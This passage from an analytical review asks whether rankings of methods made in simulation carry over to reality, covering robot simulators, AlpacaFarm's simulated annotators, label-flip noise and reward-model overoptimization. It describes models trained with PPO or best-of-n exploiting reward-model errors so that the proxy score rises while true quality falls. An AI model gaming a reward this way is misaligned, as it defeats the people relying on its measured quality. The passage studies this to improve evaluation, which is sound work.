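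For each kind of change, the researchers compared how the five policies ranked in simulation and on real robots. The average Spearman correlation was 0.400 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.700 for REALM. SIMPLER's average leaves out new objects, which it doesn't support. SIMPLER had strong results in 2024, but with a different robot arm, different tasks and older policies. A simulator that ranks one group of policies well may therefore do worse with another.

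They also measured which changes hurt each policy most. If $S_d$ is a policy's success rate under change $d$, its sensitivity to that change is

$$I_d = \frac{\max_{d'} S_{d'} - S_d}{\max_{d'} S_{d'} - \min_{d'} S_{d'}}.$$

The least harmful change scores 0 and the most harmful scores 1, whatever the policy's overall success rate. Averaged over the five policies, the sensitivities were:

| | Appearance | Positions | Wording | New objects |
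|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | not tested |

REALM ranked the policies best and most closely matched the real pattern of failures. In SIMPLER, changes in appearance did far more relative harm than in reality. The study concludes that a good simulator should make policies fail under the same changes as the real world does. This is plausible and fits the drawer results, but the evidence comes from only three simulators.

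This suggests checking how much each source of variation in a simulator affects the policies, as well as how realistic it looks. If a simulator exaggerates how much unusual lighting hurts performance, adding more unusual lighting will make the rankings depend too much on how well policies tolerate it.

Another remedy is to fine-tune each policy on a few demonstrations from the simulator before testing it there. When the researchers did this with REALM, the average Spearman correlation rose from 0.700 to 0.875, and the pattern of failures also moved closer to that of real robots. Some policies got worse at certain tasks, so higher scores alone don't explain the improvement. Fine-tuning probably helps because a policy's score in an unfamiliar simulator depends partly on how badly the unfamiliarity affects it, and a little training reduces that effect.

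Fine-tuning the policies on ten demonstrations per task gave the best overall agreement between simulation and reality. With twenty, the ranking was still reasonable, but the pattern of failures matched reality less well than with no fine-tuning. The researchers think the policies had begun to memorize the simulated tasks.

### Thousands of rooms, and a measure that did not transfer

*MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) is much more varied than SIMPLER, with over 230,000 indoor scenes, 130,000 objects and about 2,000 test cases per benchmark task. It tested policies that had not been trained in the simulator and compared the results with existing real-world tests. For picking up objects, the Pearson correlation with results from 752 real tasks was 0.96 and the Spearman correlation was 0.98. Correlations were also positive for opening and closing things, but they were based on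 fewer real trials and were more uncertain.

So a highly varied simulator can rank policies well. The contrast with SIMPLER's randomized scenes may be partly because Kim and colleagues' real tests were varied too. Those tests came from RoboArena, which distributes real-world robot evaluation over many sites, whereas Li and colleagues were trying to predict results in particular fixed scenes. Variation in the simulator may help more when it reflects variation in the real test. That would be encouraging for simulated annotators, since real annotators differ from one another. However, Kim and colleagues didn't compare their varied scenes with a narrower set, so we can't tell from their results whether variety was the cause.

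They also found that the choice of verb in an instruction could change the size of the gap between policies. π0 and π0.5, two versions of the same family of policies, differed by 14% in success at picking up objects, but the difference shrank to within 1% when the instruction used verbs that were common in their training data. A simulator that always used one phrasing could therefore make the newer policy look much better or hardly better, depending on the phrasing.

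Whether a ranking transfers also depends on what the simulator measures. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether robots complete household tasks without breaking safety rules, such as not knocking anything over. They compared three policies in simulation and on a real arm, in four settings with 30 attempts per policy, which gave twelve pairs of simulated and real results.

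The correlation was 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for success without a safety violation, but only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. On success without a violation, the three policies had the same order in all four settings. The simulator reproduced the kinds of accident that happened in reality but did not predict how often they happened. In both simulation and reality, for example, one policy sometimes opened a drawer only after knocking an object over.

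Part of this discrepancy may come from the scoring, since a program checked the rules in simulation while a human operator judged the real attempts. The real scenes also only roughly matched the simulated ones. In the larger simulated benchmark, no policy broke a rule on one of the two groups of tasks, so there may have been little variation to correlate. Still, a simulator that ranks policies correctly by success needs a separate check before anyone uses it to rank them by safety. The same would apply to a simulated annotator that has proved reliable on helpfulness and is then used to judge harm.

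### How much can five or six policies show?

These studies compare few policies because real tests are slow. A simulator that ordered five policies at random would have a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or higher with the real ranking about 12% of the time (14 of 120 possible orders), and 0.9 or higher about 4% of the time (5 of 120). REALM's 0.700 is an average over four kinds of change, which makes it somewhat stronger evidence than a single result of that size. But the four results come from the same five policies, so they aren't four independent tests.

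The real scores are uncertain too. In the three-simulator study, each policy got five real attempts per task for each kind of change, or about 45 per kind of change over nine tasks. With that many attempts, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so some of the simulators' apparent ranking mistakes may be errors in the real ranking. The researchers warn against treating their results as a definitive ranking of simulators.

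Pearson correlations from six policies are similarly imprecise. For opening and closing drawers, SIMPLER's correlations were 0.915 with matching and 0.737 with randomization. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.40 to 0.99 for matching and −0.19 to 0.97 for randomization. Both methods evaluated the same policies, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the overlapping intervals suggest, but six policies are too few to show how large the advantage of matching usually is.

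Randomizing a simulator does not always preserve the ranking of policies. The fully trained RT-1 led RT-2-X by 39 points on real robots, but that lead disappeared in the randomized scenes. With 54 real attempts planned for each policy, the lead is far too large to be chance. This one case doesn't show how often such failures occur, or whether better-chosen variation would have prevented this one.

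A high correlation can also leave the order of the best policies uncertain. On the can task, both versions of SIMPLER had correlations above 0.95, largely because they separated four good policies from two poor ones. The top three on the real robot succeeded 92%, 91% and 85% of the time, and both versions ranked those three in reverse order. With 75 real attempts per policy, these differences are small enough to be due to chance, so it isn't clear that the simulator was wrong. But a researcher choosing among the three would have learned little from the simulator, and alignment researchers often have to choose between methods that are just as close.

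## What happened when simulated annotators were made to vary like people?

Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm, a simulator with annotators designed to disagree, and ran the full pipeline with both simulated and human feedback to see whether the two ranked methods the same way. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, had already given simulated teachers a range of human-like irrationalities, because a judge who never errs is unrealistic and real people were too slow for the benchmark they wanted. AlpacaFarm came with a human ranking to check the simulated one against.

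### Thirteen annotators and a coin toss

The annotator pool has 13 prompts to three OpenAI models: five to GPT-4, four to ChatGPT and four to Davinci003, an older instruction-following model. The prompts differ in format, the number of worked examples and how many pairs of answers the model judges at once. One GPT-4 prompt includes an instruction to prefer long answers, and another includes an instruction to prefer short ones. Each model samples its reply at a high temperature, so it can give different verdicts on the same pair. The program also shuffles the order of the two answers, because simulated annotators tend to pick the one listed first.

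Most of the variety came from the choice of model. Dubois and colleagues measured how often the thirteen annotators agreed with one another and found three clusters, one for each underlying model.

They then added label noise to the training labels. For half of the pairs, chosen at random, the program ignores the annotators and picks a winner by tossing a coin. Half of those tosses give the label an annotator would have given anyway, so the overall effect is to flip 25% of labels. If the pool prefers the first answer with probability $P$, the training label favours it with probability

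$$P' = \tfrac{1}{2}P + \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

Labels from the pool of 13 simulated annotators match the majority vote of three people 65% of the time. With noise added, they should match it about 57.5% of the time. The noise also halves the cost, from $12 to $6 per thousand labels, because half the labels are chosen at random without calling a model. A thousand labels from people cost $300. The simulated annotators also judged the finished models, but without the noise, because flipping labels at a uniform rate moves every win rate toward 50% without changing their order.

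### The people and the models

For the human pipeline, the team gave 34 crowdworkers a 25-question qualifying test and kept the 16 who agreed with the authors more than 70% of the time. It later dropped a worker whose labels matched GPT-4's only about half the time, which was reasonable because random clicking would produce the same rate. Still, both filters made the human annotators more alike than members of the public are, and the second made them slightly more like GPT-4.

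Every method started from the same model, SFT 10k, which the team made by fine-tuning Meta's small language model LLaMA 7B on 10,000 example answers. SFT 10k wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions, and the team collected both simulated and human labels for each pair. The final test used 805 instructions from five public collections, with Davinci003 as the reference model.

The comparison included PPO, best-of-n sampling with 1,024 draws, expert iteration, and binary FeedME, which fine-tunes the model on the winning answer from each pair. It also included SFT 52k, which was trained on 52,000 example answers and no preferences, and four ready-made models.

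| System | Simulated win rate | Human win rate | Simulated rank | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (ready-made) | 79.0% | 69.8% | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT (ready-made) | 61.4% | 52.9% | 2 | 3 |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% | 3 | 2 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% | 4 | 4 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% | 5 | 5 |
| SFT 52k | 39.2% | 40.7% | 6 | 7 |
| SFT 10k | 36.7% | 44.3% | 7 | 6 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% | 8 | 8 |
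| Davinci001 (ready-made) | 24.4% | 32.5% | 9 | 9 |
| LLaMA 7B (ready-made) | 11.3% | 6.5% | 10 | 10 |

### How strong is a correlation of 0.98?

Two neighbouring pairs swap places, so four systems are each off by one rank. The Spearman correlation is therefore $1 - 6\cdot 4/(10\cdot 99) = 0.98$, the figure Dubois and colleagues report. The reversed pairs are 2.2 and 3.6 points apart when people judge them, which gives an MMRV of (2.2 + 2.2 + 3.6 + 3.6)/10, or about 1.2 points.

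Some of this agreement is easy to get, because any sensible judge would rank GPT-4 above an untuned LLaMA 7B. The four ready-made models were also the same in both columns, and only the judge changed. Without those four, the Spearman correlation over the remaining six methods is 0.94 and the MMRV is again 1.2 points. A random ordering of six methods would reach a correlation that high less than 1% of the time (6 of 720 orders).

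But SFT 10k and SFT 52k did not learn from preferences either, so the same two models appear in both columns. Their order reversed because the judges disagreed, and the disagreement is small and could be chance. The four methods that went through both pipelines (PPO, best-of-1024, expert iteration and binary FeedME) came out in the same order each time, which had a 1 in 24 probability of happening by chance.

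This evidence is good but limited. PPO's lead over best-of-1024 was 4.4 points with human annotators but only 1.8 points in simulation. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the difference between two win rates has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points if the errors are independent. Another sample of test instructions could easily have put best-of-1024 first in simulation.

The team also used simulation to choose which methods people would evaluate. It left out Quark and binary reward conditioning, which scored 35.6% and 32.4% in simulation, below the model they started from. If the simulator had badly underrated either method, this experiment could not have revealed it.

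Davinci003 belongs in the ranking too, since its win rate against itself is 50% by construction. PPO and best-of-1024 rank below it in simulation but above it with human annotators, PPO by 5.1 points and best-of-1024 by less than one point. With Davinci003 included, the squared rank differences sum to 12, the Spearman correlation falls to $1 - 6\cdot 12/(11\cdot 120) = 0.95$, and the MMRV rises to 1.8 points.

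A correlation of 0.95 is still high, but the new error could matter in practice. A team using the simulator to test whether PPO could make a small model better than Davinci003 would have concluded that it couldn't, but human annotators preferred the PPO model clearly more than 50% of the time. The simulator underrated all four preference-trained methods, by 1.3 to 8.3 points, and overrated GPT-4 and ChatGPT by about nine. Dubois and colleagues found that simulated annotators favour text from their own underlying model, which may explain part of the overrating.

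Simulation did better on some of the gains over SFT 10k than on others:

| Method | Gain in simulation | Gain with people |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10.1 points | 10.8 points |
| Best-of-1024 | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Expert iteration | 5.2 points | 1.4 points |
| Binary FeedME | −0.1 points | −6.4 points |

A researcher using the simulator would have concluded that PPO was worth the effort, that expert iteration gives a useful improvement, and that binary FeedME does no harm. The last two conclusions do not hold with human feedback.

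### What a single consistent annotator got wrong

None of this shows that the randomness helped. To test that, Dubois and colleagues compared the pool with one GPT-4 prompt at temperature zero, which makes its labels repeatable. That prompt and the pool both scored 65% on the usual test of a simulated annotator, which is how often it agrees with the human majority. One person scored 66%.

They differed in variance, which the team measured as the rate at which one label differs from the majority of three other labels for the same pair:

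| Source of labels | Variance |
|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 |
| Pool of 13 | 0.26 |
| People | 0.35 |
| Pool of 13 with 25% flips | 0.43 |

The team then trained reward models on labels from humans, the noisy pool and a single GPT-4 prompt, and increasingly optimized against each using PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration. With human labels, the human win rate rose and then fell, the usual sign of overoptimization. The noisy pool's labels reproduced this pattern. With the GPT-4 labels, the win rate did not fall, so a researcher would have concluded that all three methods could run much longer than they can.

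The order of methods changed too. Under the GPT-4 annotator, best-of-1024 finished far above PPO, but with human annotators PPO won by 4.4 points. A plausible reason is that picking the top score out of 1,024 goes wrong when the reward model makes large mistakes. Consistent labels are easy to learn from, so the reward model makes fewer such mistakes. Dubois and colleagues suspect that the variability of human labels degrades the reward model, which would fit this explanation.

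This is the most direct evidence that an annotator without human-like variability can rank methods wrongly, but it consists of one reversed pair of methods. The team computed no full ranking for the GPT-4 annotator, so its Spearman correlation can't be compared with the pool's 0.98. GPT-4 also replaced the pool as the judge in this test, so the reversal might come partly from GPT-4's preferences as a judge, and not only from the consistency of its training labels.

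### Was it the variety or the noise?

The noisy pool differs from the single prompt in having many annotators and in having flipped labels. Dubois and colleagues separated the two by training reward models on all four combinations and using each for best-of-n sampling with larger and larger n:

| | No flips | 25% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| **Single GPT-4 prompt** | Win rate keeps rising | Some overoptimization |
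| **Pool of 13 annotators** | Win rate keeps rising | Strongest overoptimization |

Label noise accounted for most of the effect. Without noise, thirteen varied annotators behaved much like one consistent annotator, although variety seemed to strengthen the effect when noise was added.

In the analogy with robotics, the pool of annotators is the part of AlpacaFarm that resembles domain randomization, since each annotator is a slightly different version of the judge. Flipping labels is closer to adding noise to a sensor's readings. The ablation, which people might cite in favour of randomized annotators, therefore mostly supports adding noise. It also didn't include PPO, so it doesn't show that noise is what puts PPO back ahead of best-of-1024, or that the variety among annotators affects the ranking.

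Another difficulty is how the team chose the noise level. They tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest that produced overoptimization. They had therefore adjusted the simulator until it reproduced something they had already seen with people, and then validated it on human results for the same methods. Kadian and colleagues' choice of simulator settings for their robot had a similar weakness.

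The measured variances suggest that 25% is more noise than people have. Suppose that each label matches the consensus on its pair with probability $q$. A majority of three labels then matches it with probability $m = q^3 + 3q^2(1-q)$, and the variance is

$$q(1-m) + (1-q)m.$$

The pool's variance of 0.26 corresponds to $q = 0.80$. Flipping a quarter of the labels lowers $q$ to 0.65, which gives a variance of 0.43, matching the measured value. The human variance of 0.35 corresponds to $q = 0.73$, which would require flipping only about 12% of the pool's labels. This calculation assumes that all pairs are equally contentious. If annotators are equally likely to choose either response on half the pairs and are unanimous on the rest, the required share of flipped labels is nearer 15%.

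Both rates are below 17.5%, and even at 17.5% the simulator showed no overoptimization. So if people's inconsistency worked like random flips, it would probably be too weak to explain the overoptimization that the team saw with human labels. Human errors may be less evenly spread than random flips, or the reward model may have learned systematic preferences, such as one for longer responses, as well as noise. If a simulator produces overoptimization for a different reason than human labels do, it may not reproduce it for a new method.

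Variety also did not bring the pool's majority vote closer to that of people. Dubois and colleagues compared the majority vote of four simulated labels with that of four human labels. The two differed on 38% of pairs for the pool, 35% for the noisy pool and 33% for one of the best GPT-4 prompts. These gaps are small and votes of four are unreliable, but there is no sign here that pooling removed a bias.

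### Settings that did not carry over

Dubois and colleagues tuned the strength of PPO's distance penalty separately in the two pipelines and chose a coefficient of 0.02 for human feedback and 0.002 for simulated feedback. Using the simulated value in the human pipeline would have made the penalty a tenth as strong as the one they chose for it.

The flipped labels probably account for part of this difference. They keep $P'$ between 0.25 and 0.75, so under the Bradley–Terry model the apparent reward gap between two answers can't exceed $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points, however much better one is. A true gap of three points, at which the better answer would normally win 95% of comparisons, shrinks to about one. When rewards are smaller, the same penalty is larger relative to them, so the coefficient has to be lower. But a threefold shrinkage doesn't explain a tenfold difference, and Dubois and colleagues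 note that the best coefficient also depends on when training stops.

AlpacaFarm ranked four algorithms correctly after the team had tuned PPO for each kind of feedback. This limits the result, because a method includes its settings, and the best value of PPO's most important setting in simulation was not the best with people. Some choices did carry over, such as when to stop training. In both pipelines, PPO's performance peaked after 40 to 80 of a planned 390 steps.

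Many everyday comparisons are this fine, such as those between two penalty strengths or two learning rates, and the experiment gives little reason to trust the simulator's results for them.

### The realistic simulator trained a worse model

The single GPT-4 prompt was the better annotator for training a model to deploy, but human labels were better still:

| Model | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO on human labels | 55% |
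| Best-of-16 on human labels | 51% |
| PPO on single GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| SFT 10k, the starting model | 44% |
| PPO on noisy pool labels | 43% |

Dubois and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and performance, because the simulator that behaves more like people, including in causing overoptimization, produces worse models. In a summary of the project, they warn that even with a well-chosen annotator, the transfer of simulation-trained models to human judges can be "brittle".

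In the last row of the table, PPO trained on noisy pool labels beat SFT 10k by ten points in simulation, but the gain disappeared when people judged the model. The model had evidently learned to produce responses that the simulated annotators preferred but the crowdworkers did not.

Still, the simulator correctly predicted how well PPO works as a method. PPO trained on human labels improved about as much in people's ratings as PPO trained on simulated labels did in the simulated judges' ratings. Simulated annotators don't seem to need to share all of people's tastes for rankings to carry over. It may be enough that each method is about equally good at satisfying whatever judge it trains on. Rankings would then be at risk of not carrying over for methods that exploit one kind of judge better than another, as best-of-1024 did with the consistent GPT-4 annotator.

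Human labels also vary a great deal, and the best model was trained on them, so variability can't be the whole reason for the poor model. The noisy pool is noisier than people are, and it also disagrees with them. Researchers who want a good model from AI labels tend to remove randomness. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the AI annotator judged every pair in both orders, and the reward model was trained on the averaged probability rather than a single sampled verdict.

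### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No published study appears to have repeated the full two-pipeline comparison with newer language models, so the central result still rests on LLaMA 7B, a small group of crowdworkers and fairly simple one-turn instructions. The choice of instructions also affects the rankings. When Dubois and colleagues had the simulated annotators judge the same systems on 200 real requests from a public demo, the Spearman correlation with the ranking on the 805 test instructions was 0.90, lower than the 0.98 between the simulated and human rankings.

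The most obvious gap is that the team never ran DPO, now a standard alternative to PPO, on human feedback. In simulation, the two methods tied at 46.8%. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), human judges compared them on a set of assistant dialogues and preferred PPO's answer in 45% of cases and DPO's in 29%, with 26% ties. The data and models were different, so this doesn't contradict the simulated tie, but it suggests that the two might not have tied in a human test.

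Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, came closer to a repetition. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model with both DPO and PPO on five preference datasets, two with human labels, two with synthetic labels and one built from votes on web posts. PPO had the higher average score on all five, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. This is mild evidence that the ranking of these two methods holds when the source of labels changes. However, the datasets also differed in their questions and answers, and the scores came from eleven automatic benchmarks, not from human judges.

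The closest thing to a true repetition comes from outside language research. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) trained control policies for simulated robots on two sets of preference labels. One set came from about 100 crowdworkers and the other from a scripted teacher, a perfectly consistent simulated annotator that always prefers the behaviour with the higher task reward. They combined three learning algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC) with two kinds of reward model, a simple network and a transformer, and scored each policy by the true task reward.

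The averages that Yuan and colleagues published allow a comparison of the two rankings. Over six methods, the Spearman correlation is 0.94 for tasks with a robotic hand and 0.89 for mazes, but only 0.37 for walking and running:

| Method | Scripted teacher | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| TD3BC, simple network | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| IQL, simple network | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| IQL, transformer | 69.9 | 69.1 |
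| TD3BC, transformer | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| CQL, transformer | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| CQL, simple network | 50.9 | 50.1 |

The method that scored highest with the scripted teacher came fifth of six with the crowdworkers. Its score fell by 23 points, while the scores of four of the other five methods changed by less than four points. A researcher who chose a method using the consistent, scripted teacher would have picked one of the worst for human labels. Each score averages only three training runs per task, so some of these changes may be due to chance, though a 23-point drop is large.

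Two other studies on control tasks add evidence that scripted teachers, which are perfectly consistent, can give misleading results. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that scripted and human teachers often disagreed, partly because the script misses context such as the direction a robot is heading. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one baseline did much worse with a scripted teacher than with people, although the method under study had the best average with both. Neither study tested whether a randomized teacher would have ranked the methods in the same order as human feedback did.

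The 25% flip rate has become something of a convention. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) adopted it because human annotators often disagree about 25% of the time or more, and *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses it to resemble real data. But two annotators who each independently flip 25% of their labels will disagree on 37.5% of pairs (2 × 0.25 × 0.75), which is near the top of the 25 to 40% range that Coste and colleagues cite for people. To disagree on 25% of pairs, each would need to flip only about 15% of their labels.

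Their results do show that noise can change how methods compare. They trained five reward models and combined the scores in several ways for best-of-n sampling. Without noise, three rules avoided overoptimization: taking the average score, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty when the reward models disagreed. With 25% of the labels flipped, only the last two, which are more cautious, avoided it. A comparison on clean labels would not have shown that advantage. But the final judge was a reward model trained on AlpacaFarm's human labels, so the study doesn't show whether people would see the same difference.

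*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses randomness that varies from pair to pair. Its simulated annotator is a large reward model trained on human choices, which computes each answer's probability of winning and draws the label at random using those probabilities. Labels are therefore inconsistent mainly when the two answers are close. The stated aim is again for results to carry over to people, but there was no parallel human run to check this. Such checks are often missing in the wider field. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-based reinforcement learning from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms with people other than the authors.

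## Which kinds of randomness can change which method wins?

In AlpacaFarm, flipping a quarter of the training labels affected the results far more than using thirteen different annotators. Uniform flips can change the ranking of methods when applied to the training labels, but in the final judging they only shrink the differences between methods. Annotators with different tastes can reverse the ranking at either stage, even if none of them makes a mistake.

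### Flipped verdicts in the final judging

Suppose a careful judge prefers a method's answer to the reference answer on a share $p$ of prompts, and each verdict then flips with probability $e$. The method wins a recorded comparison if it really won and the verdict stayed the same, or if it really lost and the verdict flipped. Its recorded win rate is therefore

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p.$$

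The expected gap between two methods' recorded win rates is $1-2e$ times the gap between their true win rates. This factor is positive when $e$ is below 0.5, so the method with the higher true win rate also has the higher expected recorded win rate. At $e = 0.5$ every method's expected recorded win rate is 50%, and above 0.5 the order reverses.

Smaller gaps take more labels to detect. With $e = 0.25$, a true win rate of 60% becomes 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 55%. To separate a win rate from 50% at the usual 95% level, a researcher needs about

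$$n = \frac{1.96^2\;p'(1-p')}{(p'-0.5)^2}$$

verdicts, which is 92 for a rate of 60% and 380 for 55%, or about four times as many. For small gaps, the factor is $1/(1-2e)^2$.

A test of fixed size will therefore rank methods in the wrong order by chance more often. Suppose two methods have true win rates of 55% and 52%, and each is tested on 805 prompts, as in AlpacaFarm. If their errors are independent, the better method scores higher about 89% of the time without flips and 73% of the time with $e = 0.25$.

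The formula also requires the same flip rate for every method. If annotators judge long answers less carefully, a method that writes long answers will have more of its verdicts flipped. Suppose its true win rate is 60% and its flip rate is 30%, while a method with shorter answers has a true win rate of 56% and a flip rate of 10%. The recorded win rates are then 54.0% and 54.8%, which reverses the order, and collecting more verdicts would make the wrong order look more certain.

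Real errors probably also depend on how close two answers are. Suppose method A beats the reference answer by 0.2 points of hidden score on 60% of prompts and loses by three points on the rest, while method B wins by one point on half the prompts and loses by one point on the rest. A judge who always picks the better answer gives A a win rate of 60% and B 50%. A judge who chooses at random according to the Bradley–Terry model picks A's answer about 55% of the time when it is 0.2 points better and 5% of the time when it is three points worse, so A's win rate falls to 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 35%. B still gets 50%. If people judge in this way, a simulated judge that always picks the better answer would rank A and B in the wrong order.

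### Flipped labels in training

With unlimited training labels, uniform flips would do little harm to best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the answers' scores. The formula above applies to every pair of answers, so the better answer still gets most of the labels, and a reward model can still learn the right order. The flips do shrink the gaps between scores, which changes the results of PPO and DPO at fixed settings.

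Real datasets are limited, so noisier labels make a less accurate reward model. A toy model of best-of-n shows the effect. Let the true quality $X$ of a model's answers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the reward model's score be $X + Z$, where $Z$ is an independent bell-shaped error with standard deviation $s$. If $a_n$ is the expected largest value among $n$ draws from a standard bell curve, the highest of $n$ scores averages $a_n\sqrt{1+s^2}$. On average, a fraction $1/(1+s^2)$ of any score is real quality, so the expected quality of the chosen answer is

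$$\frac{a_n}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}.$$

With perfect scores, best-of-16 reaches 1.77 and best-of-1024 reaches 3.25. With errors as large as the variation in quality ($s = 1$), they reach 1.25 and 2.30. Best-of-1024 optimizes harder and loses more (0.95 against 0.52), but both lose the same fraction, so it stays ahead. Errors can, however, change how it ranks against a method that doesn't rely on the reward model. For example, a model that reached 2.5 through extra example answers would lose to best-of-1024 under perfect scores and beat it under noisy ones.

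### Why true quality can fall

In this toy model, true quality always rises with $n$, but more slowly when the scores are noisy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derived the same property for independent, bell-shaped errors, but in their experiments true quality rose and then fell. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimized against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

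They measured optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far a model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. For best-of-n it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where RL is reinforcement learning with PPO, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then declines.

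The gold model always marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred, so the labels contained no noise. Overoptimization still occurred, so it doesn't require random labels. Reinforcement learning also reached a higher peak than best-of-n in this setup, so PPO can come out ahead without noise.

Gao and colleagues mainly blame the decline on reward models meeting answers unlike those in their training data. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, for example, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. A few very large errors can have the same effect. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has only average quality but contains something that the reward model wildly overrates, so that it outranks every normal answer. The chance that none of $n$ answers has this fault is $0.999^n$, or 98% for $n = 16$ and 36% for $n = 1{,}024$. The expected quality of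 the chosen answer is then:

| n | Perfect scores | Bell-shaped errors ($s=1$) | Rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 2.20 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 2.00 | 2.19 |
| 1,024 | 3.25 | 2.30 | 1.17 |

Best-of-1024 ranks first when errors follow a bell curve and last when there are rare, large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a related result for training with a KL penalty. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, a trained model can earn arbitrarily high reward while its true quality stays about the same. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality can grow without limit.

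Uniform flips could plausibly produce such errors when labels are scarce. Suppose an unusual phrase appears in only three training pairs and makes the answer worse each time. With $e = 0.25$, there is a 1.6% chance that all three labels are flipped, which would make the phrase look like an improvement. In a dataset with 1,000 such phrases, this would happen to about 16 of them, and a strong enough search would find answers that exploit these errors.

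More labels should reduce this problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the number of labels limits the gain. In their model, the true qualities of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, a fraction $q$ of those answers is relevant to any one prompt, and the researcher has $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$. The gain over the starting model is then at most

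$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2qM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise this limit and risks overoptimization. The experiments testing this prediction used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers. The peak gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 99% of the variation for the smallest reward model with clean labels. It explained 95% with labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model, 33.6% of which differed from the clean ones.

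Noise doesn't change the upper limit, which depends only on the KL budget and on how many answers the comparisons cover, but it can keep a method further below that limit. In the researchers' construction, which scores each answer by its share of wins against many others, this loss shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The effect of a given flip rate therefore depends on the number of labels. A simulation that copies human noise exactly but uses ten times as many labels as the human study could still overrate methods that optimize hard. Aouad and colleagues leave the test with human preferences to future work.

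### Flips that changed the order of real methods

Researchers have developed several variants of DPO that are meant to tolerate wrong labels. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) compared five of them with plain DPO on a dialogue dataset while flipping a growing share of labels. The win rates, each averaged over ten training runs, were:

| Method | No flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
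|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROPO | 86.3% | 83.6% | 82.8% | 81.2% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 84.4% | 83.9% | 82.1% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 79.7% |
| DPO | 84.5% | 81.8% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| rDPO | 84.4% | 81.6% | 81.0% | 79.7% |
| cDPO | 84.3% | 80.8% | 80.6% | 79.7% |

ROPO wins with no flipped labels, Ramp wins at 20% flips, and Sigmoid wins at 30% and 40%. The Spearman correlation between the rankings on clean labels and at 20% flips is 0.77. ROPO's 0.8-point lead over Ramp on clean labels could be chance, but Ramp's 1.5-point lead at 20% is nearly three standard errors. ROPO, Sigmoid and Ramp all stay ahead of the other three methods until 40%, where Ramp loses its advantage. Moderate noise seems to have reordered methods that were already close.

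*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) found a similar crossover. Its cautious variants of DPO did slightly worse than the baseline with little noise and better with a lot. Noise can also change how large an advantage looks. In Coste and colleagues' tests of best-of-n, combining several reward models improved on a single one by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with a quarter of the labels flipped.

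It is less settled whether the kind of flip matters. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that three kinds of noise reduced performance by similar amounts at the same rate. Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points, but above 40% it could lower performance by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at a noise rate of 45%.

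*Learning Where It Matters* (2026), on the other hand, flipped labels based on answer length, which created a preference for short answers. When 20% or more of the labels were wrong in this way, Dr.DPO, which explicitly models label noise, performed worse than plain DPO. Its noise model presumably fits random errors, but errors that all favour short answers form a pattern that a language model can learn. If human errors follow such patterns, a simulator that flips labels purely at random could overstate Dr.DPO's performance.

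### Annotators who want different things

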